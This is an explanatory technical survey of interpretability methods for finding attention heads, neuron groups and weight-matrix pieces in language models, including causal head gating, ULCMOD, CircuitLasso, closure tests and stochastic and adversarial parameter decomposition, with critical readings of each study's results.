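The correlations most likely compare how scores are distributed in each model, for example the share of heads that score below each threshold, because they appear in a discussion of those distributions. They probably don't show that corresponding heads play the same role in different models. Most pairs of models have no corresponding heads, since the 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads, the 3-billion-parameter models have 672 and the smallest has 512. Only the two 3-billion-parameter models could be matched head by head, and the main text doesn't explain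 how the others were paired.

Such curves correlate strongly even when they differ substantially, because they all rise from 0 to 1. Suppose the share of heads scoring below s is s in one model and s² in another. Half the heads in the first model and a quarter in the second then score below 0.5, but the correlation between the two curves is 0.97. The reported correlations are therefore weak evidence that the models have similar proportions of each role, and no evidence that the same heads fill those roles.

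*Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* gives some reason for caution about transferring head roles between models, although it uses ablation instead of gates. It examines heads that retrieve facts from a prompt, using eight tasks based on company filings and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Within each model, ablating the top heads for one task broadly affected the other tasks. However, the damage from ablating a task's heads in one model explained only 2 to 15% of the variation in damage in another model, after controlling for the number of heads removed.

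### How often a role survives a new seed

A head's role often changes when the fit starts from a different seed. The next table shows the percentage of heads with a facilitation score of at least 0.5 in all ten seeds, then the percentage with such a score in at least one seed.

| Dataset | 1B | 3B | 3B, instruction-tuned | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.2 / 72.1 | 1.5 / 67.9 | 0.7 / 72.8 | 1.4 / 68.5 |
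| Common sense | 3.9 / 56.6 | 4.5 / 75.4 | 3.0 / 68.2 | 18.7 / 60.3 |
| Mathematics | 38.3 / 81.1 | 24.6 / 75.1 | 18.3 / 74.4 | 25.3 / 75.0 |

Interference is even less consistent across seeds. At most 1.3% of heads interfered in all ten seeds, while between 13.8% and 59.2% did so in at least one. Across all tasks, 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering at least once.

These percentages depend on the number of seeds, since each extra seed can raise the share of heads that have a role at least once and lower the share that have it every time. On syntax, 25.6% of heads facilitate in an average run. If roles were fixed, both shares would be 25.6%. If each seed assigned the role independently at that rate, about 95% of heads would facilitate at least once and almost none would do so every time. Averaged over the four models, about 70% actually facilitate at least once and 1.2% every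 time, so the roles are more stable than under random assignment, but much closer to random than to fixed.

Roles are much more stable on mathematics, where the averages in the table are about 76% and 27%, compared with the 99.9% and 0.2% that independent assignment would give. A syntax head that facilitates in one run has about a 5% chance of doing so in all ten, compared with about 50% for a mathematics head. A single fit is therefore a poor basis for naming syntax heads, even though it may find a set of heads that works.

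Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task and overlap little. They also conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are working. For example, suppose an answer's logit should be 2, because a higher value would make the model overconfident. Two heads each add 2, and a third subtracts 2. With all three open, the total is 2 and the third head is useful. If one of the first two closes, the third head becomes harmful because it lowers the total from 2 to 0. GPT-2 has heads that suppress an answer in this way, and they are one source of self-repair.

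Incomplete fitting could produce some of the same instability, because two runs that stopped at different points would look like two different circuits. An experimenter can test for this by measuring the held-out loss under each G⁻ mask. If the losses are equally low but the heads differ, the model has alternative circuits. A high loss in one run suggests that its fit failed.

### Comparison with causal mediation

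Nam and colleagues compared their gating scores with causal mediation analysis, which uses activation patching on contrast pairs to test whether a head carries particular information. They expected mediation to miss many useful heads but make few false identifications, and gating to do the opposite. If so, most heads that mediation identifies should have high facilitation scores.

The first test used six word tasks, such as giving an antonym or translating from English to French. Each prompt showed ten examples followed by a new word. The researchers corrupted each prompt by shuffling the example answers, so that inputs and outputs no longer matched. They then patched one head at a time with its output from the intact prompt and measured how much of the correct behaviour returned. Heads that scored more than three standard deviations above the average counted as mediators.

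The second test used abstract patterns such as "flow, Started, flow", where the first and third words match. Earlier work had found three groups of heads for this task. Some represent the pattern independently of the words, some use the pattern to predict which symbol comes next, and some retrieve the word for that symbol. The prompts in each pair differed in either the pattern or the words, and patching showed which heads carried the pattern and which carried the words.

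A head may appear in only some of the sufficient sets, so the researchers fitted ten masks for each word task and twenty for the pattern tasks, and took each head's highest facilitation score. In both tests, the mediating heads scored significantly higher than the others (p < 10⁻⁸ and p < 10⁻¹⁵). All of this work used the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model.

A head's highest score over many runs is weak evidence about that head, because on the datasets in the seed table more than half of all heads reached 0.5 in at least one of ten runs. But the comparison uses the same measure for both groups, so this can't explain the difference between them. The result supports the claim that gating finds the heads that mediation finds. It doesn't show that gating correctly identified the many additional heads it found, since mediation looks for specific functions and would miss heads that help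 in other ways.

### Contrastive gating

To find the antonym of a word from ten examples, a model has to work out what the task is and then do it. Ordinary gating marks the heads for both steps as facilitating. Contrastive gating tries to separate them by fitting one mask that keeps the model good at one version of a task and makes it bad at another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}(G) = \mathcal{L}(G;\,\mathcal{D}_R,\lambda) - \mathcal{L}(G;\,\mathcal{D}_F,\lambda)$$

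where D_R is the dataset to retain, D_F is the dataset to forget, and λ is negative. As printed, the penalty appears in both terms with the same gates and the same λ, so it cancels out and λ has no effect. To favour closed gates, as Nam and colleagues intend, an implementation has to include the penalty only once.

They used the six word tasks in two formats, one with ten examples and the other with an instruction and a single example. They fitted each mask on five of the tasks and tested it on the sixth, so the mask could not succeed by memorising the test task. The results for turning singular words into plurals were as follows.

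| Mask | Accuracy with ten examples | Accuracy with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| Retain examples, forget instructions | 92% | 0% |
| Retain instructions, forget examples | 0% | 21% |

The first mask removes one ability and leaves the other almost intact. The second removes learning from examples but also most of the ability to follow the instruction, which drops by 77 percentage points, though Nam and colleagues call this loss more modest than the fall to zero.

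By the paper's count, the model could still do three of the six tasks from instructions when the mask targeted examples, and four from examples when the mask targeted instructions. Only English–French translation and changing present tense to past tense held up in both cases, and finding antonyms held up in neither. Following instructions and learning from examples therefore seem to rely on partly different heads, to a degree that depends on the task.

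A score of zero on the forgotten format also doesn't prove that the mask disabled the heads that infer the task. The objective rewards raising the loss on that format by any means, so the mask could instead disrupt the output or the model's processing of the prompt. Examining the wrong answers would help distinguish these cases. If the model gives a French translation when the examples call for a plural, it has probably misidentified the task, whereas broken text suggests more general damage.

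### What the gates cannot find

Causal head gating still depends on a dataset to define the task. It also leaves every MLP fully active, so it cannot find MLP neurons such as the six for "an". A "sufficient" set of heads is sufficient only together with all the MLPs, so a small set does not imply that the whole computation is small. When a function is spread over several heads, one number per head may also be too coarse a description.

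A closed gate is a zero ablation, so a head can count as facilitating merely because later layers rely on its constant contribution. One could change the gate so that it moves the output towards its mean instead of towards zero:

$$Z = G\cdot(AV) + (1-G)\cdot\overline{AV}$$

If a head loses its facilitation score under the new gate, it was probably supplying a constant. As with ordinary mean ablation, averages over general text would be more informative than averages over the task.

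The scores also don't show what a head does. Nam and colleagues recommend using the method for exploration, then testing specific hypotheses with methods such as causal mediation.

### Removing heads to reduce confident mistakes

In October 2026, Ren and colleagues used causal head gating to look for heads that cause overconfident errors, which are wrong answers that a model assigns high probability. They tested their method, called CoCHI, on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B with five sets of multiple-choice questions.

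They sorted answers into four classes by whether they were correct and whether the model's confidence was at least 0.5, then fitted gates separately for each class, with the model's own answer as the target. From these fits they collected and ranked the heads that facilitate confident errors and the heads that do not facilitate confident correct answers. They permanently removed the top ten heads in Llama and the top eight in each of the other models. They chose those numbers by trying every value from 1 to 20. The gating took an average of only 39 to 88 seconds per model, partly because each dataset supplied at most 40 examples.

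The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. The first row uses temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence without changing any answers.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None, with temperature scaling | 60.1% | 0.057 |
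| Final selection | 61.2% | 0.049 |
| All that facilitate confident errors | 20.4% | 0.475 |
| All that do not facilitate confident correct answers | 23.9% | 0.152 |
| Random set | 21.1% | 0.433 |

Removing every head that facilitates confident errors brings accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of those heads must also support correct answers. There is no sign of a separate circuit for overconfidence. In the fourth row, the heads left in place should be enough for confident correct answers, yet accuracy is again at the level of guessing, which casts doubt on the gating itself. The other kinds of question in the test could explain this, but the more likely reason is that Ren and colleagues fitted about a thousand gates to at most ten examples per class.

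The random set did about as badly as these broad removals, which suggests that it was about their size and much larger than the final ten heads. If so, this result doesn't show whether ten random heads would have worked as well as the selected ones.

Ren and colleagues also name the roles differently. They and PyPI's listing use "interfering" for heads that stay open when the fit rewards opening and close when it rewards closing. Nam and colleagues call these heads irrelevant. Under Ren and colleagues' and PyPI's schemes, Head 3 in the earlier example would be interfering and Head 2, whose gate closes in both fits, would be irrelevant. The sign of λ in Ren and colleagues' equation is also the opposite of the one in their description. When comparing results, the two gate values are more reliable than the role names.

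If the scores follow their description, the ranking also works against the method's purpose, because it sorts heads by the larger of their two gate values. Head 2 would score 0.04 and rank near the bottom, although it is the only one of the three that the original method identifies as harmful. Head 3 would score 0.97 and rank near the top. The final selection would consist mostly of heads that support confident errors and heads that make little difference to confident correct answers.

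The improvement over temperature scaling is small and depends on the settings. Accuracy after head removal had a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points, far more than the gain of 1.1 points. Ren and colleagues tried six confidence thresholds for sorting the answers. Only 0.2 and 0.5 gave a lower calibration error than temperature scaling's 0.057, and the other four gave between 0.064 and 0.071.

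## Grouping components by their activity, then testing the groups

Causal head gating needs a dataset for one task. To find components for tasks nobody thought to specify, a researcher can run a model on varied text, group the components that tend to be active together, and then work out what each group does. Grouping takes little compute, since recording activations requires one forward pass per prompt and no ablations. But components that are active together don't always contribute to the same function. Two neurons may both respond to French text, for example, when one helps predict French words and the other detects accents but has an output that no later component uses. Distinguishing them requires ablation because their activity looks the same.

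### Sorting neurons and samples together

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, sort all of a model's MLP neurons into modules with a method called ULCMOD. (They are not the group behind DiscoGP.) They start from a matrix A with one row per neuron and one column per text sample. Each entry is the neuron's average absolute activation over the sample's tokens, rescaled so that every neuron has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across samples. ULCMOD then divides the rows and the columns into K modules at the same time, so that module k has a set of neurons U_k and a set of samples S_k. It looks for the division that maximises

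$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_{k}\sum_{i \in U_k,\, j \in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|} \;\times\; \frac{K}{\sum_k 1/(|U_k||S_k|)}$$

The first factor is the mean activation within modules, which is high when neurons are unusually active on the samples in their own module. The second is a balance score, the harmonic mean of the module sizes. A module's size is its number of neurons times its number of samples. Without the balance score, the highest-scoring division can be one huge module and several tiny ones.

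The balance score makes the objective strongly favour modules of equal size, whether or not the model's functions are equally large. With 100 neurons, 100 samples and two modules, an even split gives two modules of size 2,500 and a balance score of 2,500. Putting one neuron and one sample in the second module gives sizes of 9,801 and 1 and a balance score of about 2, so the mean activation would have to be 1,250 times higher to compensate. Even a 60/40 split needs a mean activation 13% higher.

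The search is an alternating one:

1. Start from a rough division made with a standard clustering method.
2. Hold the samples fixed. Take each neuron in turn and move it to the module that gives the highest score.
3. Hold the neurons fixed and do the same for each sample.
4. Repeat until a full pass moves nothing.

It stops at a division that no single move can improve, which need not be the best one overall.

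Yu and colleagues compared ULCMOD with five other clustering methods on three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. These are the results for the largest model, using ten modules. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts a held-out sample's category from the average activation of each module.

| Method | Mean activation | Balance (millions) | Score (millions) | Category accuracy |
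|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULCMOD | 0.702 | 35.9 | 25.2 | 75.4% |
| Spectral co-clustering | 0.522 | 32.3 | 16.9 | 64.9% |
| K-means | 0.639 | 20.6 | 13.1 | 70.7% |
| Mini-batch k-means | 0.624 | 20.1 | 12.5 | 73.4% |
| Agglomerative | 0.518 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 73.0% |
| Spectral | 0.384 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 61.4% |

A mean activation of 0.702 means that neurons were about 0.7 standard deviations more active on their own module's samples than on average. ULCMOD's lead in the score is unsurprising, because it is the only one of the six methods that maximises it. Category accuracy is a fairer comparison, and on that measure ULCMOD leads the next best method by 2 percentage points. But the classifier is a probe, so its accuracy shows only that the module averages contain information about a sample's topic. The comparison also doesn't include a random division of the neurons.

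Yu and colleagues also used labels to select their data. They kept only samples that fitted exactly one of seven categories, such as coding, translation or ethics, and took 1,200 from each. Leaving out text that mixes subjects, such as code and mathematics, makes separate modules easier to find.

Assigning each neuron to only one module assumes that every neuron has a single main function, which is hard to reconcile with polysemantic neurons. Yu and colleagues present this restriction as a simplification and suggest looking afterwards for other modules a neuron belongs to. Neurons with no clear function must also be put in a module. Qwen2.5-7B has about 530,000 MLP neurons, so ten modules average 53,000 each, and a group like the six neurons for "an" would be too small to notice inside one. The modules Yu and colleagues describe mostly correspond to broad topics and kinds of request, such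 as algorithmic programming, creative writing and short direct questions.

Yu and colleagues do not ablate any module. They base their conclusion that mathematics and code rely on deeper layers than information retrieval solely on where the most active neurons are. Removing a tenth of all MLP neurons would probably harm performance on every task, so an ablation test would need to compare each module with random sets that have the same number of neurons in each layer.

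### Grouping predictions by their gradients

An older approach groups a model's predictions instead of its components. Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that language models learn a large number of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that larger models do better because they learn more of them. To look for these skills, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and with a loss below 0.1. For each token they computed the gradient g of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and they measured the similarity of two predictions by the angle between their gradients:

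$$s_{ij} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}\right)$$

The similarity is 1 for gradients that point the same way and ½ for gradients at right angles. If two predictions depend on the same weights, adjusting those weights should affect both losses, and the gradients should overlap.

They sorted the predictions into 400 clusters using these similarities. Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, usually made for a shared reason. Some were more abstract, such as one in which the model continued different numerical sequences. The predicted token is a possible confound, since two predictions of the same token may have similar gradients near the output even if the model reached them in different ways.

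The theory also predicts how quickly cluster sizes should fall from the largest to the smallest. The predicted slope was −1.08 and the measured slope was −1.24, but Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and found that a noisy simulation gave similar-looking curves. The sizes are therefore compatible with the theory but are only weak evidence for it.

The clustering assumes that each prediction uses one skill, which Michaud and colleagues consider unrealistic. They also call their method "neither very principled nor scalable". Their model had only 19 million parameters outside its embeddings, yet 10,000 gradients of that size contain 190 billion numbers. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the same number of gradients would contain about 80 trillion. Above all, a cluster is a list of predictions and doesn't identify the components that produced them.

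Marks and colleagues adapted this method to search for circuits without choosing a task first, and added the missing step of finding a circuit for each cluster. Some of those circuits combined separate mechanisms, so the one-skill assumption can also fail for a whole cluster. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also used gradients, from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, to sort training examples by which of several teacher models had written them. It scored 98.7% on F1, a measure that penalizes both false positives and misses. Unlike the original work, it checked its groups against known answers, but the teachers' writing styles might be easy to tell apart.

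*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) clusters tokens by a related measure, called susceptibility, and gives evidence that clusters found in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model persist in larger Pythia models, though the method is untested at frontier scale. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) writes the gradient of each fine-tuning example as a sparse sum of shared directions instead of using clusters, so one example can draw on several directions. Some of these directions also work as steering vectors, which experimenters can apply to change the model's behaviour. This is better evidence of a causal role than similarity alone, but the method still finds directions of change and not components that experimenters can remove.

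### Replacing interventions with regression

CircuitLasso, the method that Yin and colleagues propose, looks for connections between components in recorded activations, without ablation, patching or gradients. The idea is to predict each component's activation from the activations of earlier components and to keep only the predictors that help. If X is a matrix with one row per component and one column per prompt, the method solves

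$$\hat{A} = \arg\min_A \; \|X - A^\top X\|_F^2 + \lambda \|A\|_1$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second, the Lasso penalty, is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in A, and it sets most entries to exactly zero. A nonzero entry A[i, j] is an edge from component i to component j. The researchers fix an entry at zero if its edge would run from a later location in the model to an earlier one, which rules out loops. The problem is convex, so a fit can't get stuck at a poor solution as mask training can.

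Yin and colleagues tested it on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a set of transformers built so that the true circuits are known. They counted errors as missing edges plus extra edges.

| Method | Mean errors | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear version | 2.84 | 3.7 times as long |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 s |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP-IG, the edge method that averages gradients between two prompts, and took a third of the time. On the 16 artificial tasks, 81% of CircuitLasso's errors were missing edges.

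CircuitLasso was as accurate as EAP-IG, but this is a modest achievement because the circuits are tiny. One task appears to have eight true edges, and both methods made 11 errors on it, whereas an empty circuit would have made eight. CircuitLasso also benefited from prompts designed to vary the relevant detail, because Yin and colleagues pooled each task's original prompts with its corrupted ones to keep the input comparable with that of the other methods. It doesn't, however, need to know which prompts form a pair.

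Yin and colleagues warn against reading the edge weights as exact causal effects. Suppose, for example, that component u drives both v and w, with v = u and w = 2u, and that v has no influence on w. A regression using only v and w would draw an edge from v to w with a weight close to 2, yet ablating v would leave w unchanged. Recording u as well doesn't fully solve the problem, because u and v are identical, so the error and the penalty are the same whether the regression assigns the weight to u, assigns it to v or splits it between them. Such near-copies should be common in a transformer, because the residual stream carries the same information past many components.

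Yin and colleagues' own results contain a likely case. When they applied CircuitLasso to sparse features in GPT-2 small, using 8,551 sentences from a collection about grammar, they found an edge from a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature for words ending in "-self". They call it a spurious correlation and suggest that the two ideas often occur in the same sentences.

In a more practical test, they repeated the experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed gender information from a classifier of professions. CircuitLasso selected features in Gemma-2-9B in 107 seconds, compared with 908 for the earlier method, and profession accuracy was 81.5% compared with 77.1%. This time they did intervene, setting the selected features to zero, so the result supports the choice of features. It provides little evidence about edges, since all the features came from one layer. Regression is best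 used as a fast way to list candidates for ablation.

### The closure test

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) combines grouping with ablation, which ULCMOD does not use. Xu calls the procedure a closure test.

1. Run the model on 2,000 prompts. For each head, record the largest attention weight it gives to any position when the model makes its prediction. This measures how focused the head is, whatever it is focused on.
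2. Mark each head as "on" for the half of the prompts where this number is above the head's own median and "off" for the rest.
3. Predict each head's state from the states of all the others with logistic regression. The coefficients show how strongly each pair of heads is coupled once the other heads are taken into account. (This is a standard way to fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets.)
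4. Cluster the heads by the size of these couplings, and choose one cluster as the candidate.
5. Set the outputs of the candidate's heads to zero, and measure the change in loss, accuracy and the logit of the correct token.
6. Do the same for five random groups of equal size, drawn from the remaining heads. Express the candidate's effect as a z-score, its distance from the average random group in standard deviations of the random groups.

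The candidate passes if it meets three conditions. Removing it must raise the loss and lower both accuracy and the target logit. At least one z-score must be clearly beyond the random groups (Xu uses 1.8 as a rough minimum). No more than one of the five random groups may raise the loss as much when removed. Step 4 ignores the sign of the couplings, so two heads that are focused on opposite prompts can land in the same cluster.

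Xu ran the test on Pythia 1B and on OLMo 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One batch of prompts was artificial text with a repeated pattern for the model to continue, and the other was natural text.

| Model and prompts | Heads removed | Change in loss | Random groups | z, loss | z, accuracy | z, target logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, artificial | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | 1.8 | −2.0 | −2.7 |
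| Pythia, artificial | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | 2.1 | −1.2 | −2.1 |
| OLMo, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | 36.4 | −50.6 | −50.9 |
| Pythia, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | 2.0 | −9.9 | −52.5 |

Xu counts all four as passes, with the 25-head group as a weak one. The natural-text results are more convincing. Removing ten heads from OLMo cut its accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%, and removing nine from Pythia cut it from 27.9% to 21.1%. Removing random groups slightly improved the loss in both models.

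The artificial prompts are a poor test because OLMo could hardly do the task. It got 20 of 2,000 prompts right (1.0%) with every head in place, and five after the ablation. The loss rose from 9.47 to 11.33, while guessing evenly among the model's roughly 50,000 tokens would give 10.8. Removing these five heads did slightly more damage than removing all 16 heads in the layer, which Xu takes as a sign that the group is minimal. But the model was already doing worse than guessing once the five heads were gone, so there may have been little left to damage.

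Five random groups are also too few. If the candidate were itself a random group, it would do the most damage of the six one time in six, so a ranking alone can't give a p-value below 0.17. The z-scores rely on a standard deviation estimated from only five numbers, which makes it uncertain. For a z-score of 1.83, a normal curve gives a 3% probability of a result that large by chance, but allowing for the small sample raises this to about 9%. The controls for the 25-head group were weaker still. They came from the same seven layers, which have 56 heads, so each control took 25 of the remaining 31 and any two controls shared at least 19.

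The two groups with very large z-scores on natural text both came from the first few layers, where removing heads may do more damage than average, whatever their coupling. The procedure draws controls from any head outside the group, and Xu reports no matching by layer for these two tests. Random control groups from the same layers would show whether layer position explains the large scores.

Xu also used supervised labels twice, although the clustering itself uses none. Xu tried five cluster counts and kept the one whose clusters best matched an earlier labelling of the heads by what they attend to, such as the first or previous token. Xu then favoured clusters whose labelled heads shared a label when choosing the candidate. Someone without labels would have to choose the count and the candidate differently and might end up with a different group. Xu also measured the damage on the same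 prompts that had produced the clusters. This matters because clusters from artificial and natural prompts barely agreed, even in the same model.

Xu recommends the target logit as the main measure, but it can mislead. For a single prediction,

$$\text{loss} = \log\sum_{v} e^{z_v} - z_{\text{target}}$$

where z_v is the logit of token v. Lowering every logit by 3 lowers the target logit by 3 and leaves the prediction exactly as it was. In Pythia on natural text, the target logit fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by only 0.05, so the first term must have fallen by 2.95. In other words, the competing tokens lost nearly as much as the correct one. Xu reads the difference between the two measures as a sign of self-repair, but a general drop in logits would look the same. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that this group matters, and the gap between the correct token's logit and its strongest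 rival's would be a safer measure than the logit alone.

### A signal that failed the test

Xu's most useful result is a failure in OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a small router chooses which of 64 alternative MLPs, called experts, process each token. On natural text, the clusters of OLMoE's heads showed no agreement with the head labels. Xu suspected that different prompts used different experts and that pooling the prompts had blurred the pattern, so Xu then divided them into four sets by their routing and clustered the heads separately in each.

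The structure seemed to return in one set, which had 637 prompts. Its agreement with the labels was 0.191, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. To check whether smaller sets produce such values by accident, Xu divided the prompts at random ten times and recorded the best agreement each time. The ten values averaged 0.085 and none reached 0.191, which was 3.05 standard deviations above their average.

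Xu then removed a group of 22 heads found in this set. The loss fell by 0.65 on the prompts where the group had been found and by 1.25 on the others. Removing random groups lowered it by 0.08 and 0.20, respectively. The heads clearly had an effect, but removing them improved the predictions on average, and more so on the prompts where the group was supposed to matter less.

On the 637 prompts, the target logit fell by 1.52. Xu calls this the wrong direction too, although a falling target logit counts as damage under the test's criteria. Since the loss improved, the logits of competing tokens must have fallen further. Accuracy hardly changed, so these heads may mainly have been making the model more confident in wrong answers. Xu's explanation is that their output is mostly noise.

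The failure is too little evidence to conclude that grouping by activity is unsuited to mixture-of-experts models, because Xu tested only one such model and removed heads only by setting them to zero. On artificial prompts, the clusters in OLMoE matched the labels about as well as those in the other two models, but Xu didn't ablate any of them. The group also poorly represented the signal that led to it, since that signal measured agreement with head labels and only 2 of the group's 22 heads were labeled. The result does show that a grouping can pass a careful statistical test even when the group fails as a circuit.

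Attention patterns can mislead in the same way. Xu repeated the ablations on versions of the models saved during training. In OLMo after 2 billion training tokens, the heads that would later attend to the first token showed no sign of doing so, yet removing them already lowered accuracy (z = −6.1). In Pythia after 1 billion tokens, the heads that attend to the previous token had a sharp pattern, but removing them improved the loss (z = −5.4).

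### Grouping by influence or by weights

A group is more likely to pass an ablation test if it was built from a measure closer to causal effect than activity is. Shilov and colleagues, who found the six neurons for "an", scored every MLP neuron on each prompt by attribution with a zero baseline and kept the top five in each of the first 30 layers. They then linked two neurons if both were kept on the same prompt more often than their separate frequencies would predict. For example, if two neurons are each kept on 1% of ten million prompts, they would be kept together on about 1,000 by chance, and the threshold of 8 standard deviations above chance requires about 1,250.

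Ranking neurons within each layer may explain how the search found the neurons for "an" despite their weak individual effects. These neurons are spread across six layers, and each had to outrank only others in its own layer.

The researchers then ran an algorithm for finding tightly linked groups at six levels of fineness and pooled the results, so a neuron could belong to several groups. They tested whether each group was necessary and sufficient. They also checked that removing nearly all the MLP neurons in the same layers damaged the prediction. Without that check, any group would look sufficient on a prompt for which those layers don't matter.

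They tested the "an" group in both directions. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the whole group passed, 99.7% ended in "an". They then drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them, and removed all but ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers. The ten were the group's six neurons and four others that are active on most text. The median KL divergence was only 0.053. Other groups include nine neurons that choose between "is" and "are" after "there", and 42 that help with multiplication, division and unit conversion. These groups are much closer to single operations than ULCMOD's modules are. One reason for caution is that a group could pass on any consecutive run of its layers, which gives a group in six layers 21 chances to pass on each prompt.

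*The Communication Map of a Transformer* groups attention heads without running any text. It scores each pair of components by how closely the directions that one writes to the residual stream match the directions that the other reads:

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

Here W is the writer's output matrix, R is the reader's input matrix, and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For randomly oriented components, C² averages 1/d, where d is the width of the stream. One group of closely connected heads contained all five known induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Removing the group reduced the model's ability to copy from its context by 94.7%. The induction heads alone might account for most of that loss, so an experimenter would have to remove the other heads separately to find out whether they belong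 in the group.

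## Splitting weight matrices into parts that can be removed

Grouping can join heads or neurons that work together, but it can't divide one that has two functions. Many neurons are polysemantic, and a head may take part in several behaviours. One head in a small model described below places around 60% of its attention on the previous token and uses the rest for other purposes, while neighbouring heads also attend to the previous token. Closing a gate on that head would disrupt several behaviours but leave each partly intact. Parameter decomposition learns its units by splitting the model's weight matrices, rather than assuming that heads and neurons are the right units.

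### Rank-one pieces

The pieces are rank-one matrices, the simplest kind. Each is the product of two vectors, uvᵀ, and turns an activation vector x into u(v·x). In other words, it measures how much of the direction v is present in x and writes that amount along the direction u. Any weight matrix is a sum of such pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Neurons already provide one such split. Each row of an MLP's first matrix computes the input to one neuron, so the matrix is a sum of pieces, one for each neuron. An attention layer's query matrix stacks the matrices of all its heads, so a single piece can contribute to the queries of several heads.

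Every matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. Suppose a matrix copies two numbers, only one of which is nonzero on any given input. One splitting has a piece that copies the first number and a piece that copies the second. Another splitting of the same matrix has pieces that read and write along the two diagonals, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. On the input (3, 0), the second piece of the first splitting outputs zero, so removing it doesn't change the result. The diagonal pieces output (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), so both are needed. Parameter decomposition favors the first splitting because fewer of its pieces are needed on each input.

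The first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), made every component as large as the whole model. For a model with 67 million parameters, 10,000 components would contain 670 billion numbers. APD also used gradients to decide which components mattered on each input, and it worked only if the experimenter guessed roughly how many would matter. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced APD with SPD, which uses rank-one pieces. A rank-one piece of a 768 × 768 matrix has 1,536 numbers, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix.

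### Removing pieces by random amounts

SPD learns the pieces together with small networks that predict how important each piece is. Each training step goes as follows.

1. Run the original model on an input. For every piece, a small network reads v·x and predicts an importance g between 0 and 1.
2. Draw a random number r between 0 and 1 for every piece, and multiply the piece by m = g + (1 − g)r.
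3. Run the model again with the scaled pieces in place of its weights, and measure how far its output has moved.
4. Adjust the pieces and the small networks to reduce that distance, the predicted importances, and the gap between each original matrix and the sum of its pieces.

The multiplier m lies between g and 1. With r = 0.5, a piece with importance 1 stays at full strength, one with importance 0.2 drops to 0.6, and one with importance 0 drops to 0.5. So g predicts how far the piece can shrink without harm, and the random draws test that prediction. Without the penalty on importance, the networks could pass every test by predicting 1 for every piece.

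The copying example shows how this selects a splitting. On the input (3, 0), let the first piece have importance 1 and the second have importance 0, and let r for the second piece be 0.4.

| Splitting | First piece, at 1 | Second piece, at 0.4 | Total | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One piece per number | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Diagonal pieces | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.6, −0.6) | (2.1, 0.9) | (3, 0) |

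The diagonal splitting can avoid this error only by giving both pieces an importance of 1, which doubles the penalty.

Scaling each piece separately is a stricter test than the usual one for masks, which switches off everything outside the circuit at once. If two pieces add 5 and −5 to a logit, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so an ordinary mask could discard them. Scaled by 0.9 and 0.3, they add a total of 3, so SPD has to count both as important.

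Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on toy networks with known mechanisms. SPD recovered the mechanisms in all of them, including two networks that APD could hardly decompose. However, the researchers used the known mechanisms to decide which rank-one pieces to group together, and this information isn't available for a language model.

### Searching for the worst removal

Random draws can miss harmful combinations when there are many pieces. For example, 100 pieces might each have a predicted importance of 0, while half of them add 0.1 to a logit and half subtract 0.1. With random strengths, their total averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.29, so the output barely moves. Keeping all the positive pieces and removing all the negative ones shifts the logit by 5, but random sampling would almost never find that combination.

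*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a search for the most damaging combination of multipliers. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), still uses random draws, but it also adjusts the multipliers by gradient ascent to push the output as far as possible from the original, while keeping each multiplier between g and 1. Training then changes the pieces and the predicted importances to keep the output close to the original even with these multipliers.

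The search is meant to rule out decompositions that work only when exactly the chosen pieces are on. An extreme example is a lookup table with one invented piece per training input, where each piece produces the right output for its own input alone. Switching on only the matching piece reproduces the model perfectly, but studying the pieces wouldn't help explain how the model works. This decomposition fails under VPD because switching on some of the other pieces as well ruins the output.

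Passing the test would also let researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the model's answer to one prompt and another set explains its answer to a second, the two sets together should give the right answer to both prompts. Ordinary masks don't guarantee this, because pieces added for the second prompt may interfere with the answer to the first.

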